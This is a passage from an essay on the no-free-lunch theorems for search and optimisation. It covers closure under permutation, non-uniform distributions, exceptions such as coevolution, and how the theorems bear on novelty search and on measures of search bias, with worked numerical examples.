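But the count treats every set of functions as equally likely to come up in practice, and real problems aren't picked at random like that. Igel and Toussaint recognise this, and ask what would follow if the rare closed sets were the ones that matter. They answer that real problems usually have some notion of which inputs are neighbours, and limits on how f behaves between neighbours. Suppose three inputs lie in a row and f can take the values 0, 1 and 2, but can't change by more than 1 from one input to the next. The function 0, 1, 2 is allowed. Relabelling the inputs can turn it into 0, 2, 1, which jumps by 2 and isn't allowed, so the set of allowed functions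 is not closed.

A limit on the number of local minima, which are inputs with lower values than all their neighbours, can have the same effect. For example, two strings of 0s and 1s might be neighbours if they differ in one place. A function that gives 1 to strings with an even number of 1s and 0 to all others then has local minima at half of all strings. Relabelling could produce this function from much smoother ones, so anyone who thinks that nothing in their field is this jagged has ruled out a relabelled version of those smoother functions.

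### Unequal probabilities

The sharpened theorem still assumes that all functions in the set are equally likely. Igel and Toussaint proved that all algorithms perform equally on every measure if and only if any two functions that take each value the same number of times are equally likely to be the problem one faces.

With three inputs, this means that 100, 010 and 001 must be equally likely, and so must 110, 101 and 011. Probabilities can differ between classes by any amount. If 000 has a probability of 0.7 and 100, 010 and 001 have 0.1 each, no algorithm has an advantage. If 100 instead has 0.15 and 001 has 0.05, a search that starts with input 1 is three times as likely to find a 1 on its first try as a search that starts with input 3.

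A distribution over the eight functions has seven probabilities that can vary freely, because all eight must add up to 1. The condition leaves only three. A distribution drawn at random would have zero chance of meeting the condition, just as a dart has no chance of landing exactly on a line with no width. As with the count of closed sets, this result about random draws doesn't show which distributions occur in practice.

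Wolpert and Macready had already found a more general way to describe how performance depends on P(f). The probability that an algorithm a observes d in m tries is

P(d | m, a) = Σ P(d | f, m, a) · P(f)

This is an inner product, which multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds up the results. The first list describes only the algorithm and the second describes only the world in which someone uses it, so performance measures how well the two match.

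Suppose again that success means finding at least one 1 in two tries. A search that tries inputs 1 and 2 succeeds on six of the eight functions, and so does a search that tries inputs 2 and 3, though not on the same six. Now suppose the function is 100 with probability one half, and 110 or 011 with probability one quarter each. The first search always succeeds, while the second fails on 100 and so succeeds only half the time.

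Wolpert and Macready also interpret this geometrically, drawing each list as an arrow in a space with one dimension per function. For a given d, the arrows of all deterministic algorithms have the same length and make the same angle with the diagonal, which represents the uniform distribution, so they lie on a cone around it. A non-uniform distribution points in a different direction from the diagonal, and the best algorithm for it is the one whose arrow is closest to that direction. They suggest that years of research on the travelling salesman problem (finding the shortest route through a set of cities) produced algorithms that match the kinds of maps researchers care about, even though nobody has written down the distribution of those maps.

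### Where the equality fails

Many real searches try the same input more than once. Averaged over the functions {100, 010, 001}, a search that never repeats an input has a two in three chance of finding the 1 within two tries, while random draws with repeats have a five in nine chance. Wolpert and Macready avoid the issue by counting only new inputs. *Beyond No Free Lunch* (2009) shows that the closure condition no longer guarantees equal performance when algorithms can revisit inputs.

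Most practical exceptions are sets of problems that would change if the inputs were relabelled. *Minimal Conditions for Beneficial Local Search* shows that local search, which tries inputs near the best ones found so far, can beat blind search if neighbouring inputs tend to have similar values. Relabelling scatters the neighbours, so a set of problems that all have this property is usually not closed under relabelling.

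Wolpert and Macready proved a second theorem for functions that change during the search. Any two searches again have equal average results, provided one averages over all the ways the function could change and ignores the first observation. But if the way it changes is fixed, the averages can differ. Suppose the inputs lie in a circle and all the values move one place clockwise after every try. A search that also moves one place clockwise each time will always observe the same value, whatever the initial function, while a search that moves faster than the values can observe different ones.

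The counting proof needs a finite number of functions. In *Continuous lunches are free!*, Auger and Teytaud (2007) examined infinite domains. When the inputs form an endless list, like the whole numbers, the natural extension of the theorem fails, although some non-trivial distributions over functions still make all algorithms equal. On a continuous domain, such as all the points on a line, it is hard even to define "all functions equally likely". A function whose values at different points are unrelated is too irregular for the usual tools of probability, and the random functions those tools can handle generally have structure that a search can exploit. A search on a computer still has finitely many inputs, so in practice this exception is another case of structured problems.

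Wolpert and Macready found in *Coevolutionary Free Lunches* that self-play is an exception to the no-free-lunch theorems. In self-play, a set of players train together to produce a champion, who then faces opponents outside the group. Some algorithms produce better champions than others, even when their performance is averaged over all possible games.

A small example shows how that can happen. Two possible champions, A and B, can each play the same two opponents, so there are four games and 16 equally likely tables of wins and losses. A search may observe two games before it names a champion, and it succeeds if its champion would beat both opponents. One search observes both of A's games, and names A if A wins twice and B otherwise. It succeeds on seven of the 16 tables: the four in which A wins both games, and three of the other 12 in which B does. Another search observes A and B against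 the first opponent and names one that won, if either did. It succeeds on six tables. Across the 16 tables, both searches observe each sequence of results equally often, as the original theorem requires. But that theorem covers only performance measures that depend on the observed values, and success here can depend on games the search did not observe.

Sroka (2026) claims to have found violations of a different kind in *Empirical Evaluation of No Free Lunch Violations in Permutation-Based Optimization*. Sroka listed all 16 functions from four inputs to the values 0 and 1, and all 24 fixed orders in which a search could try the inputs. Every order needed the same total of 30 tries to find the lowest value of each function, as the theorem predicts. Sroka then built new test functions by adding and subtracting the old ones, and reported that some orders did better on them than on the originals.

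These violations don't hold up. One of the new functions is the sum of 0010 and 1001, which is 1011, a function already on the list. One order supposedly needs three tries on the sum and four on the original, although they are the same function. The three comes from adding the one try this order needs on 0010 to the two it needs on 1001. Sroka also concedes that the modified sets are no longer closed, in which case unequal performance wouldn't contradict the sharpened theorem anyway.

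### Do the theorems matter?

*Beyond No Free Lunch* reports that many researchers have concluded that the theorems have little consequence in practice, because realistic sets of problems are very unlikely to be closed under permutation. The uniform average includes an enormous number of noise functions, in which a candidate's value is unrelated to its neighbours' values. An engineer who designs antennas will never need to optimise such a function, and so has no reason to care that hill-climbing is useless on it. Igel and Toussaint are more measured, writing that when the conditions fail there is still no free lunch, but there is the possibility of a "Free Appetizer".

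Others think the theorems should worry researchers more than they do. Strauss and Balasubramanian, in *No Free Lunch*, suggest that a great many papers would never appear if researchers had to explain how they got round the theorem. It is fair to ask researchers to say which problems their method suits. But a method that does well on structured problems hasn't got round the theorem, because the theorem doesn't apply to those problems.

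Wolpert and Macready accepted from the start that practitioners' problems don't come from a uniform distribution. They replied that structure helps only someone who knows what it is and builds it into the algorithm. In the three-input case, suppose someone learns that one of the functions 100, 010 and 001 has been ruled out, but not which one. The set of remaining functions is not closed under permutation, so some orders of search are better than others. But if 001 is missing, input 3 is the worst place to start, and if 100 is missing, it is one of the two best. Someone who doesn't know which function is missing has no reason to prefer any order.

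Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, develops this reply. He insists that the uniform distribution is only a tool for proofs, not a claim about the world. He also proves a version that averages over distributions P(f) instead of over functions f. Averaging evenly over all possible P(f) gives every function the same average probability, by symmetry, so the original theorem applies again. An algorithm that does better than another under some distributions must do correspondingly worse under the rest. Showing that the real P(f) is not uniform therefore doesn't show which algorithm to use.

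A critic can object that this only replaces a uniform average over functions with a uniform average over distributions. Nobody believes that all distributions are equally likely either, so anyone who found the first average irrelevant will probably find this one irrelevant too. I think the objection is right if the theorem is supposed to tell us what to expect. But Wolpert mainly uses the theorem to put the burden of proof on whoever recommends an algorithm. They have to rely on some assumption about P(f), and "the world has structure" is too vague to justify the recommendation.

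Wolpert denies that past success alone can discharge that burden. Even if hill-climbing has worked on a hundred antennas, the engineer needs a further assumption to conclude that it will probably work on the next one. Wolpert makes the point with a related theorem about learning from examples. Scientists often choose between learning methods by cross-validation, which means testing each method on data it wasn't trained on and keeping the best. Wolpert imagines a scientist who keeps the worst instead. Averaged over all the functions that could have produced the data, this scientist does as well on unseen cases as one who keeps the best. Wolpert admits that it is difficult to construct functions on which keeping the worst wins, and that hardly anyone would do it. He adds that nobody has managed to state formally the assumption that makes cross-validation reasonable. In his view, attempts to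 refute the theorems by favouring simpler hypotheses also rest on an assumption about P(f).

This is a mathematical form of David Hume's problem of induction, as Wolpert acknowledges, and he applies it to all of science. That makes the result deep, but it also limits its use as an argument against any particular search. Someone who uses past experiments to predict future ones has already dropped the assumption of a uniform distribution, and can then ask empirically which algorithms suit which problems. The critics are right that the theorems don't make that question pointless, though mathematics alone won't answer it, as Wolpert says.

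Rowe, Vose and Wright, in *Reinterpreting No Free Lunch*, attribute some of the confusion to conflating the theorem with its applications. In their view, the theorem itself is about symmetry. If relabelling the inputs leaves a collection of problems unchanged, no way of choosing between labels can have an advantage. The theorem does not establish whether any real collection of problems has that symmetry.

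### What the theorems leave out

The theorems cover an algorithm whether or not it tries to raise or lower the values of f. Wolpert and Macready call f an "objective function", and Igel and Toussaint call it a "target function", but in both cases f is only a table that lists a value for each input. The fixed-order search ignores everything it observes, so it has no selection quantity, and it has the same average performance as the hill-climber.

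The theorems also do not single out a target. A suitable performance measure can specify one, but the equality holds for every measure that depends only on the observed values. Other theorems start from a single target and are more directly relevant to whether a search can succeed without favouring some outcomes.

The theorems don't refer to designers either. According to Sroka, William Dembski has used the no-free-lunch framework in arguments related to intelligent design, but an inner product is the same number however the two lists came to match. Wolpert and Macready allow for a match that is merely "fortuitous". Suppose a program tries files in alphabetical order because the computer happens to list them that way, and the file somebody needs is called "accounts". The program will probably find it much sooner than random picking would, because its bias towards names near the start of the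 alphabet suits this problem. Premise (2) of the stronger argument is that favouring outcomes amounts to having an objective. It would imply that the program had "accounts", or early names in general, as its objective, and the theorems don't support it.

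## What the theorems imply for a search for novelty

Lehman and Stanley use the no-free-lunch theorems to argue for considering searches with no objective fixed beforehand. In *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, they write that ideally there would be a "silver bullet" that could reach any objective in a reasonable time, but they cite a 1995 report by Wolpert and Macready for the claim that no such method exists. If objective-based search has no general cure for deception, they reason, it becomes important to consider alternatives.

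The theorems rule out a search method that is best for every problem. They apply to novelty search too, because they cover any rule for choosing the next candidate from earlier results. They are therefore as much a reason to look beyond novelty search as to look beyond distance-driven search.

Lehman and Stanley may mean only that nobody should assume that aiming at a goal is the best way to reach it. The theorem supports that claim, but it equally supports methods that nobody would propose, such as always breeding from the robots furthest from the exit. The case for novelty search in particular therefore has to come from experiments.

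Lehman and Stanley cite an experiment with Picbreeder, a website where visitors breed pictures. Woolley and Stanley took pictures that visitors had bred and made them the targets of an automated search, which used the same algorithm and encoding but could not effectively evolve them again. Lehman and Stanley attribute the site's success to its lack of an overall goal. But visitors got credit for any recognisable picture, while the automated search had to produce a particular one. A blind search through 100 pictures without repeats takes 50.5 tries on average if only one is acceptable, but 4.8 if 20 are. So the visitors would have had an advantage even if the method of search made no difference.

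### Knowing nothing about the search space

Interviewing Stanley on The Jim Rutt Show, Rutt points out that Trémaux's algorithm, a simple procedure that marks where it has been and backs up when it meets the same junction again, is guaranteed to solve a maze. Stanley replies that the maze is only a metaphor for problems in which we know nothing about the search space. If we take that literally and treat every arrangement of results as equally likely, novelty search does no better on average than picking candidates at random.

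Stanley does assume, however, that the space is organised. He imagines a warehouse containing everything anyone could ever invent, with computing devices in one part and paintings in another. The organisation is counterintuitive, because vacuum tubes are near computers without resembling them. Someone who has found vacuum tubes is therefore closer to finding a computer, but has no way of knowing it.

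The theorem averages over every way of shuffling the warehouse. In most shuffled versions, the things beside the vacuum tubes are unrelated to them, so finding the tubes doesn't help find anything else. Stanley's argument works only if neighbouring items are related, even if they don't look alike. That is a much weaker assumption than knowing where the computer is, but it is still an assumption about which problems the world contains.

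### Counting distinct behaviours

The theorem also applies when a search is judged by how much new behaviour it finds, which may seem a fairer test than reaching a goal for a method that only looks for new behaviour. The calculation below applies the theorem directly and is not taken from the literature.

Suppose a map f assigns each candidate a behaviour from a finite set B instead of a score. A search's performance is the number of distinct behaviours it has found after trying m different candidates. This number depends only on the behaviours observed, so by the no-free-lunch theorems, all searches that never repeat a candidate have the same average performance over all such maps.

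To find that average, suppose every map is equally likely. Each new candidate then has an equal chance of showing any behaviour, whatever earlier candidates did, as if the search were rolling a fair die with |B| sides. The chance that a particular behaviour fails to appear in m rolls is (1 − 1/|B|)^m. Adding up the chances that each behaviour does appear gives the expected number of distinct behaviours:

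|B| · (1 − (1 − 1/|B|)^m)

With four behaviours and three tries, this is 4 × (1 − 27/64), or about 2.31.

The first try always shows a new behaviour. The second shows one with probability 3/4, whichever candidate the search picks, and the third with probability 9/16, averaged over whether the first two behaviours matched. The three probabilities again add up to 2.31. A search that deliberately returns to candidates near familiar ones has the same chances at every step, because under a typical map those neighbours are no more likely than other candidates to behave in familiar ways.

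Lehman and Stanley suggest that evolutionary algorithms may need "richer gradients of information" than an estimated distance to a fixed goal, and offer novelty as one. Where a robot stops is more informative than its distance from the exit, since two robots can both be 2 metres from the exit on opposite sides of a wall. But when all maps from networks to behaviours are equally likely, even a complete description of one robot's behaviour carries no information about what an untried network will do. Novelty search and distance-driven search are therefore equally likely to find the exit. If one of the four behaviours is reaching the exit, any search has a 58% chance of seeing it in three tries.

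In the same interview, Stanley describes novelty search as a gamble with a potentially high payoff. It can be riskier than other searches, with better possible results, only if some maps are likelier than others. As Igel and Toussaint state the theorem, all searches have the same number of functions at each level of performance, so their results have the same spread as well as the same average. In the example, every search finds one behaviour on 6% of maps, two on 56% and three on 38%.

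Marshall and Hinton come close to this calculation in *Beyond No Free Lunch*. They call a performance measure "sensible" if it depends only on the set of distinct values a search has seen and never falls when that set grows. The number of distinct behaviours meets both conditions. They show that a randomly chosen search without repeats can be expected to do at least as well on such measures as a randomly chosen search with repeats. With eight candidates and four behaviours, for example, three random draws find an average of 2.31 distinct behaviours without repeats and 2.11 with them. A search avoids this loss by remembering which candidates it has tried, rather than by pursuing unfamiliar behaviour.

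### Two maps for eight candidates

Searches can differ once the map from candidates to behaviours is fixed. Suppose the candidates are the numbers 0 to 7 and the behaviours are the numbers 0 to 3. A search starts at 0, takes a step of 2, and repeats the step as long as the last one led to a new behaviour. This is a crude version of breeding from candidates whose behaviour was new.

One possible map divides the candidate's number by 2 and rounds down. The search tries 0, 2 and 4, and observes behaviours 0, 1 and 2. Another map takes the remainder after division by 4. The search tries the same candidates, because the step to 2 still leads to something new, but it observes behaviours 0, 2 and 0. It therefore finds three different behaviours under the first map and two under the second. A second search that moves one candidate at a time gets the opposite result.

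| Search | Divide by 2 and round down | Remainder after division by 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Tries 0, 2, 4 | 3 behaviours | 2 behaviours |
| Tries 0, 1, 2 | 2 behaviours | 3 behaviours |
| Three at random, no repeats | 2.57 on average | 2.57 on average |

Random picking has the same average on both maps because each map assigns every behaviour to exactly two candidates. Three candidates can be chosen from eight in 56 ways, and 20 of those miss a given behaviour, so the average is 4 × (1 − 20/56), or 2.57. This is higher than 2.31 because 2.31 is the average over all maps, including those on which some behaviours are rare or absent.

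The set of 2,520 maps that assign each behaviour to two candidates is closed under permutation. The search that tries 0, 2 and 4 finds three behaviours on each of 1,440 maps, which is 0.43 above the random average, and two on each of the other 1,080, which is 0.57 below it. The total gain and the total loss are both about 617.

A search that adapts more to its results can do well on both maps in the table. Suppose it moves one candidate at a time until a step leads to nothing new, then switches to steps of 2. With four tries, it finds three behaviours on the first map and all four on the second, for an average of 3.5, compared with 3.14 for random picking. The result of the second try distinguishes the two maps, so the designer needs to assume only that the search will face one of them. Over all 2,520 maps, this search also averages 3.14.

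Novelty search needs a map from candidates to behaviours in which altered copies of novel candidates show new behaviour more often than altered copies of other candidates do. Choosing novel parents is an inductive bias, because it treats a parent's novelty as a sign of more novelty nearby.

Smoothness alone doesn't guarantee this. On the first map, neighbouring candidates always behave the same or nearly the same, yet the search that moves one candidate at a time wastes its second try. If alterations change behaviour too little, a novel parent produces offspring that behave much as it does, and if they change behaviour completely at random, it doesn't matter which parent the search chooses.

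### Mazes are not arbitrary maps

In Lehman and Stanley's experiment on 360 mazes, novelty search beat selecting parents at random, which is evidence that real mazes have the right kind of map. They made the mazes by repeatedly dividing an empty space with walls, leaving one gap in each wall so that every open point was reachable from every other, and chose the start and exit at random. This randomises only the layout, because the robot still moves one square at a time, for at most 200 steps, and walls still block it. No arrangement of walls can make every change to a single instruction send the robot somewhere unrelated, but the average over all maps includes such cases.

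Lehman and Stanley suggest that random selection may waste evaluations on programs that do the same thing, while distance-driven search may waste them trying to escape dead ends. Novelty search also benefited more than the other two methods when they raised the limit from 200 generations to 400 and then 600. But all three methods did worse as the shortest route to the exit grew longer, and none reliably solved many mazes with routes of more than 80 squares. Even with a population of 500 programs and 600 generations, novelty search's tendency to find new stopping places often wasn't enough to reach a distant exit.

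Lehman and Stanley say that novelty search particularly suits domains that are deceptive, have an intuitive way to describe behaviour, and limit which behaviours are possible. These conditions are part of the assumption that Wolpert says anyone recommending an algorithm should supply, but they leave out how a candidate's behaviour relates to that of its altered copies. The two maps in the table have the same four possible behaviours, described in the same way, but only one suits steps of 2.

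Proofs that seeking variety helps also depend on assumptions about the problem. *Quality-Diversity Algorithms Can Provably Be Helpful for Optimization* (2024) studies MAP-Elites, an algorithm that divides behaviour space into cells and keeps the best candidate found in each. Its proofs cover particular classes of problem, including set cover, in which the task is to choose sets with the lowest total weight that together contain every item on a list. MAP-Elites still uses an objective to choose the best candidate in each cell, so these proofs don't show that novelty alone would work.

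### Judging whole archives

A novelty search produces many candidates, and the theorem might not apply when we compare whole collections. Corne and Knowles (2003) examined a similar question for searches with several objectives in *No Free Lunch and Free Leftovers Theorems for Multiobjective Optimisation Problems*, and confirmed that the theorem still holds when each candidate receives a list of scores instead of one. This result also covers behaviour descriptions, since they are lists of numbers.

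They also proved a no-free-lunch theorem for problems that share a Pareto front, which is the set of results that can't be improved on one objective without getting worse on another. Even if an engineer knew all the best compromises between cost and weight, all searches would perform equally well on average across all problems with that front, because the front doesn't show which designs produce those compromises.

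Corne and Knowles did find an exception for measures that compare two searches directly. Their "free leftovers" theorem shows that, on a certain comparative measure, every search outperforms some other search when the results are summed over all problems of a certain kind. A simpler measure shows how this can happen. Suppose that one of three inputs is the right one, and three searches try them in different orders:

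| Order | Right input is 1 | Right input is 2 | Right input is 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 1 try | 2 tries | 3 tries |
| 3, 1, 2 | 2 tries | 3 tries | 1 try |
| 2, 3, 1 | 3 tries | 1 try | 2 tries |

Each order takes two tries on average. But the first order is faster than the second in two of the three cases, the second is faster than the third in two, and the third is faster than the first in two. As in rock, paper, scissors, winning a head-to-head comparison doesn't make any of them the best. The maze results don't depend on this exception, because the experimenters counted each method's successes separately.

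Archives can create a more useful exception. Knowles (2003), in *(No) Free Lunch Theorems for Multiobjective Optimization*, cites a companion paper called *Some Multiobjective Optimizers are Better than Others*. One search can be better than another on average simply because the two differ in which results they keep. Suppose two searches each make three tries, there are four possible behaviours, and performance is the number of distinct behaviours in the final archive. A search that keeps every result averages 2.31 over all maps, while one that keeps only its last two averages 1.75.

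This difference holds without any assumption about the map, but it comes from storage, since random picking with the larger archive also averages 2.31. Novelty search could be at a disadvantage, because it leaves behaviours out of its archive if they are too similar to earlier ones. Wiegand regards the archive as the product of a novelty search, but *Quality-Diversity Optimization* (2020) describes the archive mainly as a tool for computing novelty and treats the final population as the outcome. On that view, behaviours that the population has lost would not count, and a random search that stored everything could score higher.

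### What this means for the two premises

These calculations support premise (1), that every search that does better than chance favours some outcomes. On the map that divides by 2 and rounds down, 32 of the 56 sets of three candidates show three behaviours. A search without repeats that averages more than 2.57 behaviours must pick one of those 32 sets more often than random picking does.

It need not favour any single candidate or behaviour, though. Suppose the eight candidates are arranged in a circle, so that 0 follows 7, and a search starts at a random candidate and then takes two steps of two places each. It always finds three different behaviours on this map, yet it tries every candidate equally often and finds every behaviour equally often. Premise (1) holds for this search only if an "outcome" is a whole set of finds. This is a very limited kind of favouring, since the search favours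 varied sets over repetitive ones and nothing else.

Premise (2), that favouring outcomes amounts to having an objective, still has no support. On both maps in the table, the search that repeats a step of 2 as long as this brings new behaviour tries the same candidates as a program that reads the numbers 0, 2 and 4 from a list. Both find the same behaviours, so they favour the same outcomes to the same degree. But only the search chooses its steps by whether they lead to something new, so whether either has an objective depends on what "objective" means.

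## Whether a search can be free of bias

Premise (1) is that every search that does better than chance favours some outcomes. Shortening this to "every search is biased" could change its meaning. In *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations* (1980), the computer scientist Tom Mitchell made a well-known argument of this kind about learning, that a learner with no bias can't classify a case it hasn't seen. By bias he meant any reason, other than fit to the examples, for preferring one generalisation to another. This is now usually called inductive bias.

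### A learner with no bias

Suppose mushrooms differ only in whether the cap is red or brown and whether it has spots. There are then four kinds of mushroom, and 2⁴ = 16 possible rules about which kinds are poisonous. A learner has seen three of the kinds:

- brown without spots, which is safe
- brown with spots, which is safe
- red without spots, which is poisonous

Now the learner has to classify a red mushroom with spots. Only two of the 16 rules fit all three examples, and they disagree about this mushroom. A learner that rejects only the rules its examples contradict has no reason to prefer either, and more examples of the same three kinds won't give it one.

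With a bias, the learner can predict whether the new mushroom is poisonous. If it assumes that poison depends on a single feature, the only rule that fits the examples is that red mushrooms are poisonous, so it predicts that the new one is poisonous. If it assumes that only one kind of mushroom is poisonous, it predicts that the new one is safe. Both assumptions fit the examples equally well, so the examples can't show which is right.

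An unbiased learner could still toss a coin and be right half the time. Mitchell's argument therefore shows that such a learner can't do better than guessing on unseen cases. The argument relies on the same kind of counting as the proof of the no-free-lunch theorem.

### Bias towards a target

Montañez, Hayase and colleagues (2019), in *The Futility of Bias-Free Learning and Search*, extend Mitchell's argument to search and turn bias into a number. They use four symbols:

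- Ω is the finite list of everything the search could pick.
- t is the target, a fixed set of k items from that list.
- F is an information source, which gives the search its starting information and evaluates its picks. For a learner it would be the training examples, and for an evolutionary algorithm the fitness function.
- D is a distribution over the information sources that the search might face.

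On each try, the search has some probability of picking an item in the target. The average of this probability over a whole run is the success per try, q(t, F). Montañez and colleagues prefer this measure to the chance of succeeding at least once, which rises with the number of tries. They define bias as

Bias(D, t) = (average of q(t, F) over D) − k/|Ω|

The last term, which they call p, is the success rate of uniform random sampling. Suppose a search has four possible outcomes and, averaged over its information sources, picks them with these probabilities:

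| Outcome | Search | Uniform sampling | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.25 | +0.15 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.25 | +0.05 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.25 | −0.05 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.25 | −0.15 |

The four biases add up to zero. Montañez and colleagues prove that the biases for all targets of any given size add up to zero, a result they call conservation of bias. For targets of two outcomes, the bias is +0.2 for A and B, +0.1 for A and C, −0.1 for B and D, −0.2 for C and D, and zero for the other two pairs. Each outcome belongs to three of the six pairs, so the success rates on the six pairs must add up to 3 for both the search and uniform sampling.

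A and D form one of the pairs with zero bias, even though the search picks A four times as often as D. A search can therefore be unbiased towards a particular target without being uniform.

Conservation also allows a search to gain on more or fewer targets than it loses on. If the probabilities were 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1, the search would have a small positive bias towards three outcomes and a larger negative one towards the fourth. But strong positive biases must be rare. In a maze with 100 cells, a search with a bias of at least 0.2 towards a cell picks it at least 21% of the time, so it can have such a bias towards four cells at most. In general, a search can have a bias of at least b towards no more than p/(p + b) of the targets of a given size, where p is the probability that a uniformly random choice hits a target of that size.

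### What zero bias rules out

The paper takes its title from the result that a search with zero bias towards a target succeeds at exactly the rate of uniform random sampling, p. This is because bias is defined as the search's success rate minus p.

Uniform random sampling has no bias towards any target, so not every search is biased. However, a search cannot beat chance on a target without being biased towards it.

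An unbiased search is equivalent to uniform random sampling only in its chance of success per try. A search that tries every cell of a maze once, in random order, has no bias towards any cell, yet on average it finds the exit sooner than uniform sampling with repeats. Montañez and colleagues therefore overstate their case when they conclude that "unbiased algorithms are useless".

Uniform sampling hardly counts as a search, but a process that depends heavily on what it observes can also have zero bias. Imagine a treasure hunt in a maze of 100 cells, where every cell contains a note naming the cell to try next. There are 100 versions of the maze, and within each version all the notes name the same cell. The search starts in a random cell and follows the note it finds there, so it makes two tries:

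- If the notes name the exit, the first try succeeds 1% of the time and the second always does, for a success per try of 0.505.
- If the notes name any other cell, the second try always fails, and the success per try is 0.005.

When all 100 versions are equally likely, the average is (0.505 + 99 × 0.005)/100 = 0.01, which equals chance. The notes determine the second try in every version, but the bias is zero because they lead to a different cell in each version. If every maze instead had notes that gave the exit's location, the same program would have a bias of +0.495.

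Bias in this sense therefore isn't a property of the search alone. Montañez and colleagues write that beating uniform sampling requires "a predisposition in the algorithm towards a desired target". The treasure hunter has no such predisposition, since it would go just as readily to any other cell. It does have an inductive bias, because it treats the notes as directions instead of warnings, but this bias doesn't favor any particular cell. Part of the trouble may be that Montañez and colleagues, as they acknowledge, use "bias" both for the number and for the predisposition they think causes it.

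The number also differs from Mitchell's notion of bias. A mushroom learner with no inductive bias, for example, picks at random between the two rules that fit its examples. If the examples are accurate, it picks the correct rule half the time, compared with one time in 16 for uniform sampling from the 16 rules. Its bias towards the correct rule is therefore 7/16, all of which comes from the examples. But eight of the 16 rules are right about red mushrooms with spots, and the learner picks one of those half the time, just as uniform sampling would. Its bias towards those eight rules is therefore zero, which matches Mitchell's conclusion.

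### How many information sources can help

Montañez and colleagues also limit how often a search can do well. Call an information source favourable if it gives the search a success per try of at least q. The probability that a source drawn from D is favourable is then at most

(p + bias)/q

This follows from averaging. With one exit among 100 cells, p is 0.01. If the bias is zero, the average success per try is also 0.01, so at most 2% of sources can reach 0.5, because they would already account for the whole average. If the bias is 0.2, the average rises to 0.21 and the limit to 0.21/0.5, or 42%.

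The treasure hunt comes close to the second limit. With equally likely versions, 1% of the mazes are favourable and the limit is 2%. If 41% of the mazes have notes that name the exit, the bias is 0.2, 41% of the mazes are favourable and the limit is 42%. But a positive bias doesn't guarantee that any source is favourable. A search whose success per try is 0.21 on every source also has a bias of 0.2, yet no source reaches the 0.5 needed to be favourable.

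Montañez and colleagues apply the limit to a classifier with 2¹⁰⁰ possible ways to label its cases. They assume that 2¹⁰ of these have an error rate below 10%. Without bias, the chance of getting a dataset that gives the classifier a success rate of one half is then at most 2⁻⁸⁹. But 2¹⁰ seems much too low. With 100 cases and two labels for each, about 2⁴¹ labellings contain fewer than ten mistakes. That raises the limit to about 2⁻⁵⁸, or roughly three in a billion billion, which is still negligible.

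They also consider every possible weighting of a fixed set of information sources, and show that few weightings produce a large bias towards a given target unless the set was already favourable. In the treasure hunt, the formula gives an upper limit of 2.5% for the share of weightings with a bias of at least 0.4, and the actual share is about 4 × 10⁻⁷². They conclude that a favourable weighting is difficult to find. But rare things aren't always hard to find, and anyone who knows where the exit is can write its location in the notes. The count doesn't explain how people come by such knowledge, which is a separate problem.

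### Uniform over what?

All of these numbers compare a search with uniform sampling from Ω, so they depend on what the list contains. The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand published a famous illustration of the difficulty in 1889. Draw a chord, a straight line between two points on a circle, at random. How likely is it to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle? The answer depends on how one draws the chord:

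- Pick two random points on the circle and join them. If one corner of the triangle is at the first point, the chord is longer than the side when the second point falls on the arc between the other two corners. That arc is a third of the circle, so the answer is 1/3.
- Pick a random radius and a random point along it, and draw the chord that has this point as its midpoint. The chord is longer when the point is less than halfway out from the centre, so the answer is 1/2.
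- Pick a random point anywhere inside the circle as the midpoint. The chord is longer when this point lies in an inner circle of half the radius, which has a quarter of the area, so the answer is 1/4.

Each method samples something uniformly. If a search draws chords by the second method and its target is the long chords, its bias is zero relative to that method, +1/6 relative to the first and +1/4 relative to the third.

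In 1973 the physicist Edwin Jaynes argued that 1/2 is the right answer if the result shouldn't depend on the circle's exact size or position. So a symmetry can sometimes single out one distribution. It's hard to see which symmetry would do this for the networks that could control a robot, or for the robot's possible behaviours.

This ambiguity arises in evolutionary search because the search alters genotypes, the coded descriptions of candidates, while the experimenter is usually interested in behaviours. Suppose there are ten possible controllers for a legged robot, of which seven make it fall over, one makes it hop, one makes it shuffle and one makes it walk. Picking controllers uniformly produces a walk 10% of the time, compared with 25% if the four behaviours were produced uniformly. Relative to uniform behaviours, the first search has a bias of −0.15 towards walking and +0.45 towards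 falling over. The second has the opposite biases relative to uniform controllers, so no search of these ten controllers could be unbiased in both senses.

*Geodesics, Non-linearities and the Archive of Novelty Search* (Salehi, Coninx and Doncieux, 2022) presents a case in which genotypes and behaviours correspond one to one, yet sampling genotypes uniformly does not always sample behaviours uniformly. The behaviours lie along a spiral that winds outwards 15 times. A genotype can specify a point on the spiral either by its angle, counted from the centre through all the turns, or by its distance along the curve. Both codes reach the same behaviours. But because the inner turns are shorter, the first half of the angles covers only about a quarter of the curve, so uniform sampling of angles puts half the samples there.

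The choice of code also affects mutation. Salehi and colleagues changed the genotypes by random amounts, typically about 0.3. If the genotype specifies the angle, a change of that size moves the behaviour about 0.03 units along the curve at an angle of 10 radians, but about 0.28 units at the outer end. A mutation that is equally likely to raise or lower the angle therefore moves the behaviour further if it goes outwards than if it goes inwards.

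### Novelty search as uniform sampling of behaviours

Doncieux, Laflaquière and Coninx (2019), in *Novelty search*, argue that novelty search approaches uniform random search of the behaviour space in the long run. They point out that the algorithm cannot sample this space directly, because it can only choose genotypes, which have a complex relationship to behaviours. They model the process and check that the model is consistent with a standard novelty search experiment.

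An idealised novelty search would always produce whichever of the robot's four behaviours had come up least often. In the long run, each behaviour would account for a quarter of its tries, even though seven of the ten controllers fall over. The search would have no bias relative to a uniform choice of behaviours, but relative to a uniform choice of controllers it would have a bias of +0.15 towards each of walking, hopping and shuffling. It would therefore find a walking robot more often than picking controllers at random would, without favouring walking over hopping.

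Bowman and Grindrod object that a search with an archive should do better than uniform random sampling, because its new samples can depend on earlier ones. It does do better on some measures. For example, the idealised search finds all four behaviours in its first four tries, while four uniform random draws find 2.7 on average. But both produce each behaviour equally often, so the objection doesn't show that novelty search is biased. Bowman and Grindrod also describe the claim as being about the parameter space, whereas Doncieux and colleagues make it about the behaviour space. In the robot example, uniform sampling produces walking 10% of the time in the parameter space and 25% of the time in the behaviour space.

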